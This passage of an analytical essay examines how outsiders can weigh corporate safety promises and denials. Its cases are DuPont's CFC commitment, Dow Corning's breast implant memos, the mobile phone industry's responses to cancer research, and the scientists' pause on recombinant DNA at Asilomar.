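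Fear of liability has the least support as an explanation for DuPont's decision to stop producing CFCs. If the company had continued after the panel's report, lawyers for skin cancer patients could have quoted its promise in court, but patients would have struggled to trace a cancer to one company's gas. Heckert worried about liability in general, and complained in 1994 about a law that could make a company pay to clean up a whole waste dump when it had contributed a fraction of one percent of the waste. But he did not mention liability when explaining the CFC decision, and Maxwell and Briscoe do not list it among the causes.

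Most plausibly, regulation and the prospect of new markets had made DuPont willing to leave the CFC business by 1986, and the panel's report determined when it announced a complete exit. DuPont thus kept its promise after doing so had become much cheaper. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise in 1976, when CFCs were more profitable and the company had no good substitutes.

### A test for stated conditions

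A company that makes a conditional promise gains reassurance now and accepts a possible cost later. In simplified form,

expected cost of promise = chance the harm is real × chance the promise then falls due × cost of stopping or backing out, whichever is lower

Suppose one company privately puts the chance of harm at 5% and another puts it at 60%. Each would gain $20 million from reassuring the public with a promise to stop production if harm is shown. Stopping would cost $500 million, while breaking the promise might cost $100 million in lost goodwill, so either company would do better to break it. If the promise is vague, a real harm might trigger it only 10% of the time. Its expected cost is then $0.5 million for the confident company and $6 million for the worried one. Both gain by making it, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about what either believes.

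Now suppose the promise is precise enough that a real harm would trigger it 90% of the time, and that backing out would cost $400 million. The expected cost rises to $18 million for the confident company and $216 million for the worried one. Only the confident company still gains by making the promise, so the promise is a useful signal.

A promise needs four features to work this way. The first three make its condition more likely to be met if the harm is real, and the fourth makes the promise harder to break. All four apply to any conditional commitment, including those in AI companies' safety frameworks.

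| Feature | DuPont's promise in 1975 | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| A named measurement | "Reputable evidence" of a health hazard | A stated percentage of ozone loss |
| A named judge | None, so DuPont decided | The National Academy of Sciences |
| A deadline | None | A date for the Academy's verdict, and a fixed number of years to end production |
| A cost of backing out | Bad publicity | A large payment under a signed contract |

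DuPont could have written most of the stronger version in 1975, because the federal task force had already chosen the Academy as its judge. Other companies later showed that precise commitments were practical. The Los Angeles Times' *4 Major Firms Agree to Cut or End Release of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* reported that AT&T promised to halve its use of CFCs by 1991 and end it by 1994. In 1988, 15 makers of foam food packaging agreed to sign pledges to switch to safer substitutes by the end of the year.

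The measurement is the hardest part to get right. If DuPont had promised to stop once the Academy predicted a 10% ozone loss, it would have had to stop by 1980, when the Academy's forecast was 16%. Three years later the forecast was 2–4%, which would have made that decision look like a mistake. Waiting for an observed loss avoids such reversals, but by then much of the damage is unavoidable. A better promise might have been to limit production after a high forecast and stop it completely after an observed loss.

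A promise with all four features shows that a company is confident, but the company may still be wrong. Many of the mortgage insiders who bought second homes in 2005 would probably have accepted a precise condition about house prices, because they didn't expect prices to fall. But the condition would have forced them to act once prices fell, however sincere they had been.

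## Silicone breast implants: damaging memos and a denial that mostly held up

Dow Corning, the leading American maker of silicone breast implants, had files that looked almost as damning as those of the cigarette companies. Its employees wrote to one another about leaking gel, ruptured shells and missing research, while the company assured the public that its implants were safe. Juries that saw these papers awarded millions of dollars to women who blamed the implants for diseases of the immune system. Epidemiologists then found those diseases about as common in women with implants as in women without them.

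A silicone gel implant is a rubbery shell around a loose mesh of molecules soaked in silicone fluid. Small amounts of the fluid seep through the shell, a process the industry called "gel bleed". Surgeons began using the implants in 1962, 14 years before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over medical devices, so no regulator had reviewed them. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) estimated that 1.5 to 1.8 million American women had breast implants by 1997. About 70% of the operations were to enlarge the breasts, and the rest to reconstruct them after a mastectomy.

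The main fear was that escaped silicone would make the immune system attack the body's own tissues, causing connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and scleroderma. In February 1992, Dow Corning said it had known for 20 years that some gel would seep out, but that its officials did not believe this would cause health problems (Los Angeles Times, *Data Raises New Concerns on Breast Implant Safety*).

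### How the documents came out

Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants* recounts that the lawyer Dan Bolton found many of the documents in a Dow storage area. In 1984, he used them to win a case for Maria Stern. A San Francisco jury blamed her immune disease on her implants and awarded her $211,000 in compensation and $1.5 million in punitive damages. A court order sealed the evidence. In 1991, Bolton used the documents again, along with newer ones, to win $7.3 million for Mariann Hopkins. He gave several of them to the FDA, which had never seen them.

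In January 1992, the FDA asked manufacturers to suspend sales. Dow Corning released many of the memos in February and left the implant business in March. In April, the FDA limited silicone gel implants to women who were having breast reconstruction and took part in research. Lawsuits against Dow Corning rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to 19,092 three years later. In December 1992, a Houston jury ordered another manufacturer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, to pay a woman $25 million. Lawyers and expert witnesses admitted that her symptoms amounted to "a bad flu". Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, facing about 410,000 potential claims.

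The Hopkins jury gave its verdict years before the large studies of implants and connective-tissue disease, so the jurors had to rely on expert opinion and the company's own documents.

### What the memos showed

The Ninth Circuit's *Hopkins v. Dow Corning Corp* (1994), which upheld the award, sets out the most damaging evidence. Dow Corning created a task force to bring a new gel implant to market in less than five months. One member warned of "a possible gel bleed situation", but the company ignored design changes that would have made leakage less likely. It made each shell with a single dip because this was "easier" and "cheaper" than the several dips that would have made the shells more uniform. It also told salespeople to wash their samples with soap and water in the nearest restroom because the implants became oily with handling.

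An appeals court reviewing a jury's verdict reads the evidence in the winner's favour, so this is close to the plaintiff's version of events. The University of Virginia's teaching case, *The Dow Corning Corporation*, tells the story from the development team's side. The company's chemists thought the new gel needed no more tests, because women had carried the same ingredients in their bodies for ten years. Its biologists replied that a new combination of them did, and managers sided with the biologists. An outside laboratory then began a 90-day test of the gel in rabbits. Dow Corning, eager to launch, asked whether the test could end ten days early, and the laboratory agreed.

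The laboratory saw inflammation that faded over the 80 days and attributed it to injury from the implantation. The Ninth Circuit describes what appears to be the same study as evidence that the gel caused an immune response.

Other memos show that staff didn't know how the implants behaved in the body. The Roanoke Times' *Implant Testing Stalled* (1992) quotes A.H. Rathjen, who led the task force. In 1976, 16 months after the launch, Rathjen was still asking whether anything migrated out of the implant. "Yes or no!" Rathjen wrote. Company scientists had urged managers for years to carry out critical safety studies, but managers put the studies off for more than a decade. Thomas Talcott, an engineer, resigned in 1976 in what he described as a protest. In 1992, Robert Rylee, who ran the health care business, conceded that the company probably should have done some studies it hadn't.

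A few documents come closer to showing that Dow Corning knew of a danger. It had put implants into four dogs, which seemed well after six months but had inflammation after two years that the court called an immune reaction. Years later, the company released the results without the unfavourable findings. Citeline's *Dow Corning Criminal Prosecution for Withholding Silicone Safety Data* reports an accusation by the consumer group Public Citizen that the company had also left 29 safety studies out of a 1989 report to the FDA. According to the group, one study from 1974 showed that silicones used in implants could act as an adjuvant in guinea pigs, meaning that they could stimulate the immune system. (Dow Corning's own later disclosures had revealed that the 29 studies existed, and it said it was checking why it had omitted them.)

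Leaving out the bad results was misleading whether or not implants cause disease. But the results did not show that implants made women ill. An adjuvant strengthens the immune response to some other foreign substance, which is different from making the body attack itself. Dow Corning later announced that its gel could act as an adjuvant in rats under specific conditions, according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. The Institute of Medicine accepted that silicone had modest adjuvant effects in animals, but found no sign that they mattered for patients.

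The company's scientists gave their own account in a May 1992 interview, reprinted in Epi Monitor's *Historical Interviews*. Robert LeVier, who had worked there for 20 years, based the case for safety mainly on 329 laboratory studies. He knew of about 50 cases of rheumatic disease in women with implants, published over 28 years, and thought they might be coincidental. But the company had not sponsored an epidemiological study of rheumatic disease until about ten months before the interview. LeVier said it had been a mistake to stop thinking about a feared harm because it seemed biologically implausible. This sounds like a sincere dismissal based on too little evidence, although by then the company had good reason to present its past conduct as an honest mistake.

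### What the epidemiologists found

Gabriel (1994), in *Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders After Breast Implantation*, reported a Mayo Clinic study of all the women in Olmsted County, Minnesota, who had received implants between 1964 and 1991. There were 749 of them. The researchers matched each with two local women of about the same age who had no implants, and used medical records to follow both groups for about eight years. Five women with implants and ten of the 1,498 without them developed one of the specified connective-tissue diseases. Adjusting for the slightly different lengths of follow-up gives

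relative risk ≈ (5 ÷ 5,842 woman-years) ÷ (10 ÷ 12,433 woman-years) ≈ 1.06

A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so the study could not exclude a risk almost three times as high. Of the symptoms the researchers examined, only morning stiffness was significantly more common among women with implants. When researchers test many symptoms, one may stand out by chance.

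The study also shows how thousands of sick women could sincerely but mistakenly blame their implants. If 1.5 million women with implants fell ill at the same rate as the Olmsted County women without them, about 1,200 would develop one of these diseases every year by coincidence.

*Silicone breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases and symptoms* (Sánchez-Guerrero, Colditz and colleagues, 1995) analysed 14 years of data from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running survey of American nurses, and found no increased risk of connective-tissue disease among women with implants. The follow-up ended in May 1990, before the alleged link received wide media coverage. That coverage might have made women with implants more likely to notice symptoms and seek a diagnosis, which would have inflated the apparent risk.

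The funding effect is a reasonable worry here. According to SourceWatch's *Science Under Pressure*, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised Dow Corning that it would need evidence from seemingly independent third parties to restore its reputation. But that advice could not have influenced what nurses reported before mid-1990, and two later reviews were well protected from the company's influence. Sam Pointer, the judge who oversaw the federal implant lawsuits, appointed four experts with no connection to the litigation. After two years and $800,000, they concluded in December 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants cause disease. Only the federal health department funded the Institute of Medicine's 1999 review, which examined 17 epidemiological reports on connective-tissue disease and found them remarkably consistent in showing no increased risk.

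Critics replied in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say* that the studies included too few women with implants. The Mayo study was too small to detect even a doubling of a disease as rare as scleroderma, and another study included only one woman with implants. This is a fair criticism of the individual studies, but pooling them helps. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Meta-Analysis Shows No Association Between Breast Implants and Connective-Tissue Disease* describes a 2000 analysis that combined 20 studies and found no association. Lee, Cook and colleagues (2011) acknowledged in *Prospective cohort study of breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases* that one large retrospective study suggested a small increase in risk, but they thought its design was too limited to settle the question. The evidence therefore makes a large effect very unlikely but cannot rule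 out a small one.

### Which denials held up

Dow Corning's most specific safety promise was about durability. In its 1970s patient booklets, the company told women that an implant should last "for a natural lifetime" (extracts reproduced in Dow Corning, 1995). The 1970–1975 version included the caveat that nobody had yet had an implant for that long, but the extract from the 1977–1979 editions does not. In a December 1977 memo, company official Frank Lewis wrote that ruptures were "still recurring at an inordinate rate".

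Rylee later said most of the surgeons' complaints were about implants that broke during insertion, and that reported ruptures never exceeded 0.5%. If Lewis meant the same kind of rupture, his memo is weaker evidence of how long an implant would last in the body. Still, the company had been warned that its shells were fragile. The National Academies' *Implant Catalogue*, a chapter of the 1999 review, cites rupture rates of up to 95% after 12 years for thin-shelled implants made between 1972 and the mid-1980s. These rates may be too high, because women whose implants cause trouble are more likely to have them removed and examined.

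The broadest claim appears in Burson-Marsteller's *Pre-FDA Hearing Media Plan* (1991), which listed "Breast implants are safe" among the messages to promote. But the company had told surgeons in its own 1985 package insert that the long-term effects of loose gel were unknown.

| Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Leaking silicone does not cause connective-tissue disease | Held up, though a small increase in risk remains possible |
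| Implants do not cause breast cancer | Held up |
| Implants should last a lifetime | Failed |
| Implants are safe, without qualification | Failed, because of frequent local complications and a rare lymphoma |

The Institute of Medicine called local complications the "primary safety issue". These include rupture, infection, repeat operations and painful tightening of the scar tissue around the implant. It also found that manufacturers had changed their designs with little or no testing first. This finding supports the biologists and engineers who had asked for more testing.

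Doctors recognised the lymphoma later. It is a cancer of the immune system that grows in the scar tissue or fluid around an implant, usually years after surgery. FORCE's *What people with breast implants should know about rare cancers* (2026), an update from a patient organisation, links it most strongly to textured implants. By June 2024, the FDA had received reports of 1,380 cases worldwide, including 64 deaths. The manufacturer Allergan recalled its Biocell textured implants in 2019. The 1999 review had found no evidence tying implants to any specific cancer, but studies of a few thousand women can easily miss a disease this rare.

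Some patients and researchers still argue that implants cause a wider illness, with symptoms such as fatigue, joint pain and poor concentration. The FDA had received 10,318 reports of "breast implant illness" by June 2024. According to Uscher's *What Is Breast Implant Illness?*, some experts suspect an autoimmune or inflammatory reaction. Some patients improve after having their implants removed, but FORCE describes the cause as unclear. The 1999 review rejected an earlier proposal for a new syndrome partly because the syndrome's definition required patients to have implants, so nobody could check whether women without implants had it equally often.

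The FDA let silicone gel implants back on general sale in 2006. Since 2021, manufacturers may sell breast implants only to providers who go through a checklist of risks with each patient. The agency has advised women with textured implants but no symptoms not to have them removed as a precaution (Ashar, 2024, *CDRH's Continued Commitment to Breast Implant Safety*).

### Carelessness and knowledge

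Most of the damaging memos showed that Dow Corning had cut corners or had not looked for long-term harm, not that it knew silicone was causing the diseases it denied causing. Either kind of memo can ruin a company's reputation, but only one showing that the company knew of the harm is direct evidence that its denial is false.

Suppose an insider's denial has raised an outsider's estimate that a product is safe from 50% to 80%, as in the earlier example. A memo then reveals that the company never studied the question. The denial is now worth nothing, because a company that has not looked could issue it whether the product was safe or not. The outsider should return to 50%, but has no reason to drop to 20%, because employees who don't know whether a product causes disease cannot reveal the answer in a memo. (An untested product may be somewhat more dangerous than a tested one, so a small further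 drop could be justified.)

A memo showing that managers avoided a test because they expected bad results falls between the two. It shows what they believed, as some of the tobacco companies' documents did, whereas Rathjen's memo shows only frustration at not knowing.

Dow Corning's files contain both kinds of evidence. Lewis's memo described a known problem, that the implants were rupturing too often, and the company's claim about their durability proved wrong. Its claim about disease held up, and there Rathjen's memo had only raised a question nobody had answered. One case doesn't prove a rule, but this one shows why an outsider should check which claim a memo contradicts.

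Dow Corning hired Griffin Bell, a former US attorney general, to investigate its implant business, and he found that the company had falsified manufacturing records, including oven charts for the gel. The falsification is a good reason to distrust the company's other records, but it doesn't show that silicone causes lupus.

The manufacturers' carelessness mattered more directly to the FDA than to a jury deciding what had made Hopkins ill, because they had to show the agency that their implants were safe. In September 1991 the FDA concluded that their data proved neither safety nor harm. In February 1992 its advisory panel could therefore recommend restricting implants even though it concluded that nobody had established a causal link with autoimmune disease.

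## Mobile phones and brain cancer: public-relations tactics behind a denial that has held up

The mobile phone industry planned how to respond to unwelcome research before it was published and recruited outside experts to reassure the public, much as the tobacco companies had done. Yet more than thirty years after the first widely publicised accusation, studies of phone users have not established that phones cause brain cancer.

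A phone held to the ear sends some of its radio energy into the head. Unlike X-rays, this radiation is too weak to break the bonds in DNA, so many scientists doubted from the start that it could cause cancer. Others thought it might do so in some unknown way, and worried most about glioma, a cancer of the cells that support the brain's neurons.

### The lawsuit and the industry's research programme

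In 1992, David Reynard of Florida sued the phone maker NEC and the service provider GTE Mobilnet over the death of his wife, Susan, from a brain tumour at 33. On January 21, 1993, Reynard told the television host Larry King that the tumour was "exactly in the pattern of the antenna", according to The New York Times' *Do Cellphones Cause Brain Cancer?* (2011). Shares in the cellular company McCaw fell more than 5% the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Suit Over Cellular Radiation Raises Hazard Questions* (1993) reported that Susan had used the phone for six or seven minutes a day. A federal judge dismissed the suit in May 1995 because the claim lacked adequate scientific support.

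Industry executives responded to the broadcast by claiming that thousands of studies proved phones safe, though Multinational Monitor notes that people dispute whether those studies existed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Are Mobile Phones Safe?*, governments had paid for much research on radio waves, but little of it proves that phones are safe. Mays Swicord, a radiation scientist at the FDA, was more candid than the executives: "Our data base is weak." The executives' conclusion has held up, but they did not have the proof they claimed.

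The Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA) then promised $25 million for research and chose the epidemiologist George Carlo to run the programme, later named Wireless Technology Research. In July 1993, an FDA official reprimanded the association's president, Thomas Wheeler, for announcing that he expected the new research to find phones safe. Wheeler may have sincerely expected this, but saying so as the sponsor made the research less convincing.

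Gregson (1997) reported in *Motorola Memo Raises Questions About WTR Research* that the programme was approaching its final year without having completed any of its radiation studies on rats or cell cultures. A dispute over who would protect the scientists from lawsuits had delayed the work.

Carlo had been close to the industry and wrote the introduction to its 1994 media manual on health and safety, but by 2000 he was accusing the industry of playing down the risks. *Carlo book points finger at CTIA, Wheeler* (Gregson, 2000) describes a book in which Carlo and the journalist Martin Schram recount a 1993 coaching session for press interviews. Carlo proposed saying that the research so far had raised no red flags. Wheeler found this too weak and replied, "We need to say phones are safe." CTIA denied interfering and said that Carlo had been completely independent.

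Carlo's doubts deserve less weight than an insider's usually do. By the time the book appeared, the industry was no longer paying for his research, and he was claiming more than $350,000 from CTIA. Carlo said new findings of genetic damage had changed his mind, which may be true, but later studies of phone users did not support his warning about cancer.

### The Motorola memo

In 1994, Henry Lai and Narendra Singh of the University of Washington exposed rats to microwaves for two hours, at a power level that safety standards allowed. They found about 30% more single-strand DNA breaks in the animals' brain cells than in those of unexposed rats. Cells repair most such breaks, but a faulty repair can lead to cancer.

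On December 13, before the Lai-Singh results had appeared, Norman Sandler of Motorola's communications department sent a memo about them to Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm that had advised Dow Corning on breast implants. *Motorola, Microwaves and DNA Breaks* (Microwave News, 1997) published the memo, in which Sandler wrote that he thought "we have sufficiently war-gamed the Lai-Singh issue". An executive had demanded a forceful sentence or two to put "a damper on speculation".

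Sandler enclosed a draft strategy paper that advised Motorola to stay out of view and let Carlo's scientific group deal with the press first, then CTIA. Motorola was also recruiting independent experts "willing and able to reassure the public", and the paper suggested including geneticists with no background in radio waves. The public could learn almost nothing from such an expert's reassurance, because Motorola would not have recruited an expert who disagreed.

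However, nothing in the published documents suggests that anyone at Motorola thought phones were dangerous. Sandler gave Burson-Marsteller the same scientific arguments he proposed to use in public: that Lai and Singh had used a higher frequency than phones did, that other studies disagreed with theirs and that nobody had repeated the experiment. The executives argued only about how prominent to make the point about frequency. This is weak evidence of sincerity, since people drafting a press statement have little reason to record their private doubts. But the memo doesn't reveal a gap between private beliefs and public statements like the one in the tobacco files.

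The draft also argued that if phone signals damaged DNA, cancer rates should have risen among people exposed to radio waves. That argument was weak in 1994, when few people had used a mobile phone long enough to develop a tumour from it, but it has since become one of the industry's best.

In a 1997 letter that RCR Wireless published as *Motorola counters research memo*, Motorola's communications director, Albert Brashear, said the company had commissioned an independent attempt to repeat the experiment. He also cited a study of more than 93,000 Motorola employees, whose rate of death from brain cancer was significantly lower than the national average. Employed people tend to be healthier than the general population, so that comparison was biased in the company's favor.

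Jerry Phillips, one of the researchers Motorola paid, found more DNA damage at some exposures and less at others. He told University of Washington Magazine that Motorola said the results weren't ready for publication and offered more money to continue the experiment. Phillips published them in 1998 and then lost his funding. If his account is right, Motorola was more willing to fund a study that might embarrass it than to see the results published. An industry-funded group at Washington University in St. Louis later failed to reproduce the damage, though Lai and Phillips objected that it had measured DNA breaks differently.

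Lai did not use a mobile phone and made family members use headsets. That is good evidence that Lai believed in the danger, but sincere people can be wrong whether they warn of a risk or dismiss it.

### Who paid for the experiments

In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (2006), Huss, Egger and colleagues tested whether funding source was linked to the results of 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to radio waves like those from phones. They counted the experiments that reported at least one statistically significant effect on outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels or reaction times.

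| Source of funding | Experiments | Reported at least one significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Public agencies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) |

The odds of an industry-funded experiment reporting an effect were 4 to 8, compared with 9 to 2 for a publicly funded one:

odds ratio = (4 ÷ 8) ÷ (9 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.11

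The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.02 to 0.78. The gap remained when Huss and colleagues adjusted separately for quality, size and design.

Besides choosing which studies to fund, a sponsor can produce such a gap by influencing the exposure or the outcomes measured, or by leaving unwelcome results unpublished. Chance alone should have produced the opposite gap, with more false alarms in industry experiments, because they typically reported 17.5 outcomes, compared with 10 in publicly funded ones. A test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect, so an experiment with ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

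Huss and colleagues suggest that the publicly funded results could have been biased too, because public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, which could exaggerate effects. The experiments with mixed funding were the best conducted. A funding effect is therefore a reason to give a sponsor's studies less weight, but not to treat their reassuring results as evidence of harm.

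It also matters little for the question of cancer. These experiments typically had 20 volunteers and lasted about half an hour. Huss and colleagues left out studies of disease in the population because practically all of them were publicly funded. Two members of the team later contributed to that evidence, Anke Huss through the COSMOS study of phone users and Martin Röösli through a 2024 review for the World Health Organization (WHO). Both the study and the review found no increase in brain tumours.

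### Tumours in phone users

Many early studies compared people with brain tumours to similar people without them, and asked both groups how much they had used a phone. The largest, Interphone, covered 13 countries. It found no overall increase in risk, but more gliomas among people who reported the most hours of calls.

Patients may remember their calls differently from healthy people, especially if they already suspect that the phone caused their tumour. In some studies, tumours were more common on the side of the head where people said they held the phone and less common on the other side, with no increase overall. Phones are unlikely to protect the opposite side of the brain, so it is more likely that patients misremembered which ear they had used.

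In 2011, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classified radio-frequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic". It relied mainly on two large studies of this kind and judged the evidence in both humans and animals limited. The label means that a causal link is credible but that chance or bias could also explain the findings. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, still listed phones among the cases where "the jury is still out". That was reasonable because few studies had covered more than ten years of use.

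COSMOS avoided the memory problem by asking people about their phone use before any tumour appeared. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 149 of more than 250,000 participants in five European countries developed glioma over a median of 7.1 years. The estimated relative risk for each additional 100 hours of calls was 1.00. For people with at least 1,908 hours of calls it was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.86, so the study alone cannot exclude a substantial increase among the heaviest users.

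Microwave News' *COSMOS* (2024) objected that the paper did not separately analyse glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma, which made up about 70% of the cases. The objection is fair, but a large increase in glioblastoma would probably have shown up in the total.

*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), a wider review commissioned by the WHO, analysed 63 articles from 22 countries. Phone users' relative risk of glioma was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13) and did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The review concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones probably do not increase the risk.

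Critics published two rebuttals of the review in 2025, one claiming that serious flaws undermined its conclusions. They also distrust the review's lead author, Ken Karipidis, who is vice chair of ICNIRP, the international commission that recommends exposure limits. Some of the critics belong to ICBE-EMF, a group set up to oppose ICNIRP, so both sides have positions to defend.

Cancer registries offer a check that does not depend on either side's choice of studies or on anyone's memory. In simplified form,

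proportional rise in cases = share of people exposed × (relative risk − 1)

If 80% of adults had used phones for long enough and use raised the risk of glioma by half, cases would rise by 40%, enough to show up in cancer registries. Karipidis and colleagues report that simulations of this kind, which also allow for the delay before a tumour appears, rule out a 50% increase in risk after ten years of use. *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Pappas, 2026) reports that brain cancer rates in Australia have not risen in the past 20 years. But if phones raised the risk by only 5%, cases would rise by 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of better diagnosis or an ageing population.

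### Tumours in rats

The best remaining evidence for the feared harm comes from animals. *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* summarises a $30 million study of rats and mice that the US government's National Toxicology Program completed in 2018. In male rats, the study found "clear evidence" linking radiation to heart tumours and "some evidence" linking it to brain gliomas. It also found DNA damage in some tissues, which partly supports Lai and Singh. The results for female rats and for mice were unclear.

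The exposed male rats also lived longer, which gave them more time to develop tumours. Between 50% and 62% of them survived to the end of the study, compared with 28% of the unexposed males. The researchers exposed the animals' whole bodies and warned against applying the results directly to people.

A second WHO-commissioned review, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen and colleagues, 2025), expressed high certainty that radiation increases both kinds of tumour in male rats. Germany's radiation protection office and a group led by Karipidis rejected that conclusion, and Mevissen's team replied to both. Even Mevissen's review describes inferring human risk from rat studies as particularly complex.

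In January 2026, Japanese and Korean teams published partial repetitions of the American study, using one dose between its middle and highest doses. Neither found a significant increase in tumours or any DNA damage. In its review, *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), ARPANSA, the Australian radiation agency where Karipidis works, calls the methods rigorous but concedes that 70 rats per group may be too few to detect rare cancers.

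Critics quoted in Microwave News' *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026) make the same objection more forcefully, and arithmetic supports them. If radiation gave 2% of rats a heart tumour, there would be a 24% chance that a group of 70 had none (0.98⁷⁰). The new studies weaken the American result but don't refute it.

### Why outsiders could check the denial

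Lai told the University of Washington's magazine in 2005 that the largest experiment in history was already under way and would give an answer in "about 10 or 15 years, maybe". This was possible because so many people used mobile phones. About 15 million Americans had one in 1993, and the world had 8.6 billion subscriptions by 2022. Many countries already recorded every brain cancer, for reasons unrelated to phones, and governments paid for most of the large studies. The industry could not easily change the number of gliomas in a national registry, though it could influence laboratory experiments.

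The same growth has made some questions harder to answer, because researchers struggle to find people who don't use a phone, and users now hold their phones to their heads less than they did in 1993. An advisory group has recommended that IARC re-evaluate radio waves between 2025 and 2029. In September 2026, the US health department asked for information on the subject, including personal stories of harm. Researchers can use such stories to decide what to study, but not to establish what caused an illness, as Reynard's case illustrates.

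### What aggressive public relations reveals

A company has much the same reason to hire a public relations firm whether an accusation is true or false, because both can drive away customers. Suppose 90% of companies facing a true and damaging accusation run an aggressive campaign, and 80% of those facing a false one do. Discovering a campaign would raise the chance that the accusation is true from 50% to only 53%.

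The details of a campaign can be more revealing, for example if an executive privately accepts the accusation or stops a study for fear of its result. The Motorola memo contains no evidence of either. Phillips's account of the delayed results comes closer, but wanting more work on an inconsistent result is also normal in science.

Public relations can do damage even when a company is right about the risk. Wheeler's advance announcement and the programme's slow progress gave people good reason to distrust the industry's research, so its $25 million did little to reassure them, and they had to wait for studies that the industry did not control.

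## Recombinant DNA: scientists who raised an alarm and then withdrew it

In 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop some of the most promising experiments in their field because the work might spread cancer or other diseases. Within four years, some of them were arguing that they had exaggerated the danger and that Congress should not legislate against it. Unlike the cigarette and phone companies, these scientists were dismissing their own warnings. An outsider had to judge whether they had changed their minds because of new evidence or because they were tired of the restrictions.

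### The feared accident

To make recombinant DNA, researchers first cut DNA with a restriction enzyme, which cuts at a particular sequence. Some restriction enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which let any two pieces of DNA cut by the same enzyme stick together, whatever species they came from. Researchers typically insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass to one another. They then put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the gene as it multiplies.

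In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. He feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer.

According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg first dismissed the objection but abandoned the plan a few months later. He went ahead with the experiment that interested him more, which put bacterial genes into SV40 and helped him win a Nobel Prize in 1980. Abandoning the plan was a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than the story usually suggests.

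There was already some reassuring evidence about SV40, which had contaminated early polio vaccines given to several million people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that scientists who met in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates among these people, although they had too little data to be sure. But they could learn nothing from this about the effects of viral genes inside a gut bacterium.

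### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

By the summer of 1973, researchers could combine almost any DNA. The following July, a committee led by Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself.

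The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to oversee experiments that would measure the danger. The tobacco companies had also promised research, but they had first told the public they believed their product was harmless.

Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It disrupted the work of some scientists, including Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, who promised to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. Others faced only a brief delay, since the pause lasted seven months. In the middle of it, Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method that two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert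 Boyer, had developed.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the legal experts there warned that if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful, less well-informed people would step in. One law professor described the lawsuits that an infected laboratory worker might bring. Fredrickson writes that these talks made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

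On the last morning, they voted to resume most experiments with safeguards and to keep deferring the most dangerous. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter. Earlier in the week, when Watson called for an end to the pause, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. Her question is a good test of any withdrawn warning, because a change of mind without new information is better evidence about the speaker than about the danger.

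NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in mid-1976. These banned a few kinds of experiment and sorted the rest by estimated hazard. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, or both.

### Three tests of the danger

For a laboratory experiment to start an epidemic, several things would have to go wrong in turn:

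chance of an epidemic = chance of escape × chance that the bacteria survive or pass on the gene × chance that the gene causes disease × chance that the disease spreads

Each of these is the chance that a step happens once the earlier steps have happened. If all four were 1%, the chance of an epidemic would be one in 100 million. Nobody in 1974 could estimate these chances reliably, but researchers could test some of the steps.

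Researchers first tested whether the bacteria could survive in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories since. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson and H. Williams Smith had volunteers swallow K-12 and looked for it in their stools. It disappeared within days and seldom passed plasmids to the bacteria in the gut. They presented evidence of this low risk at Asilomar, so Watson could have given Singer at least a partial answer.

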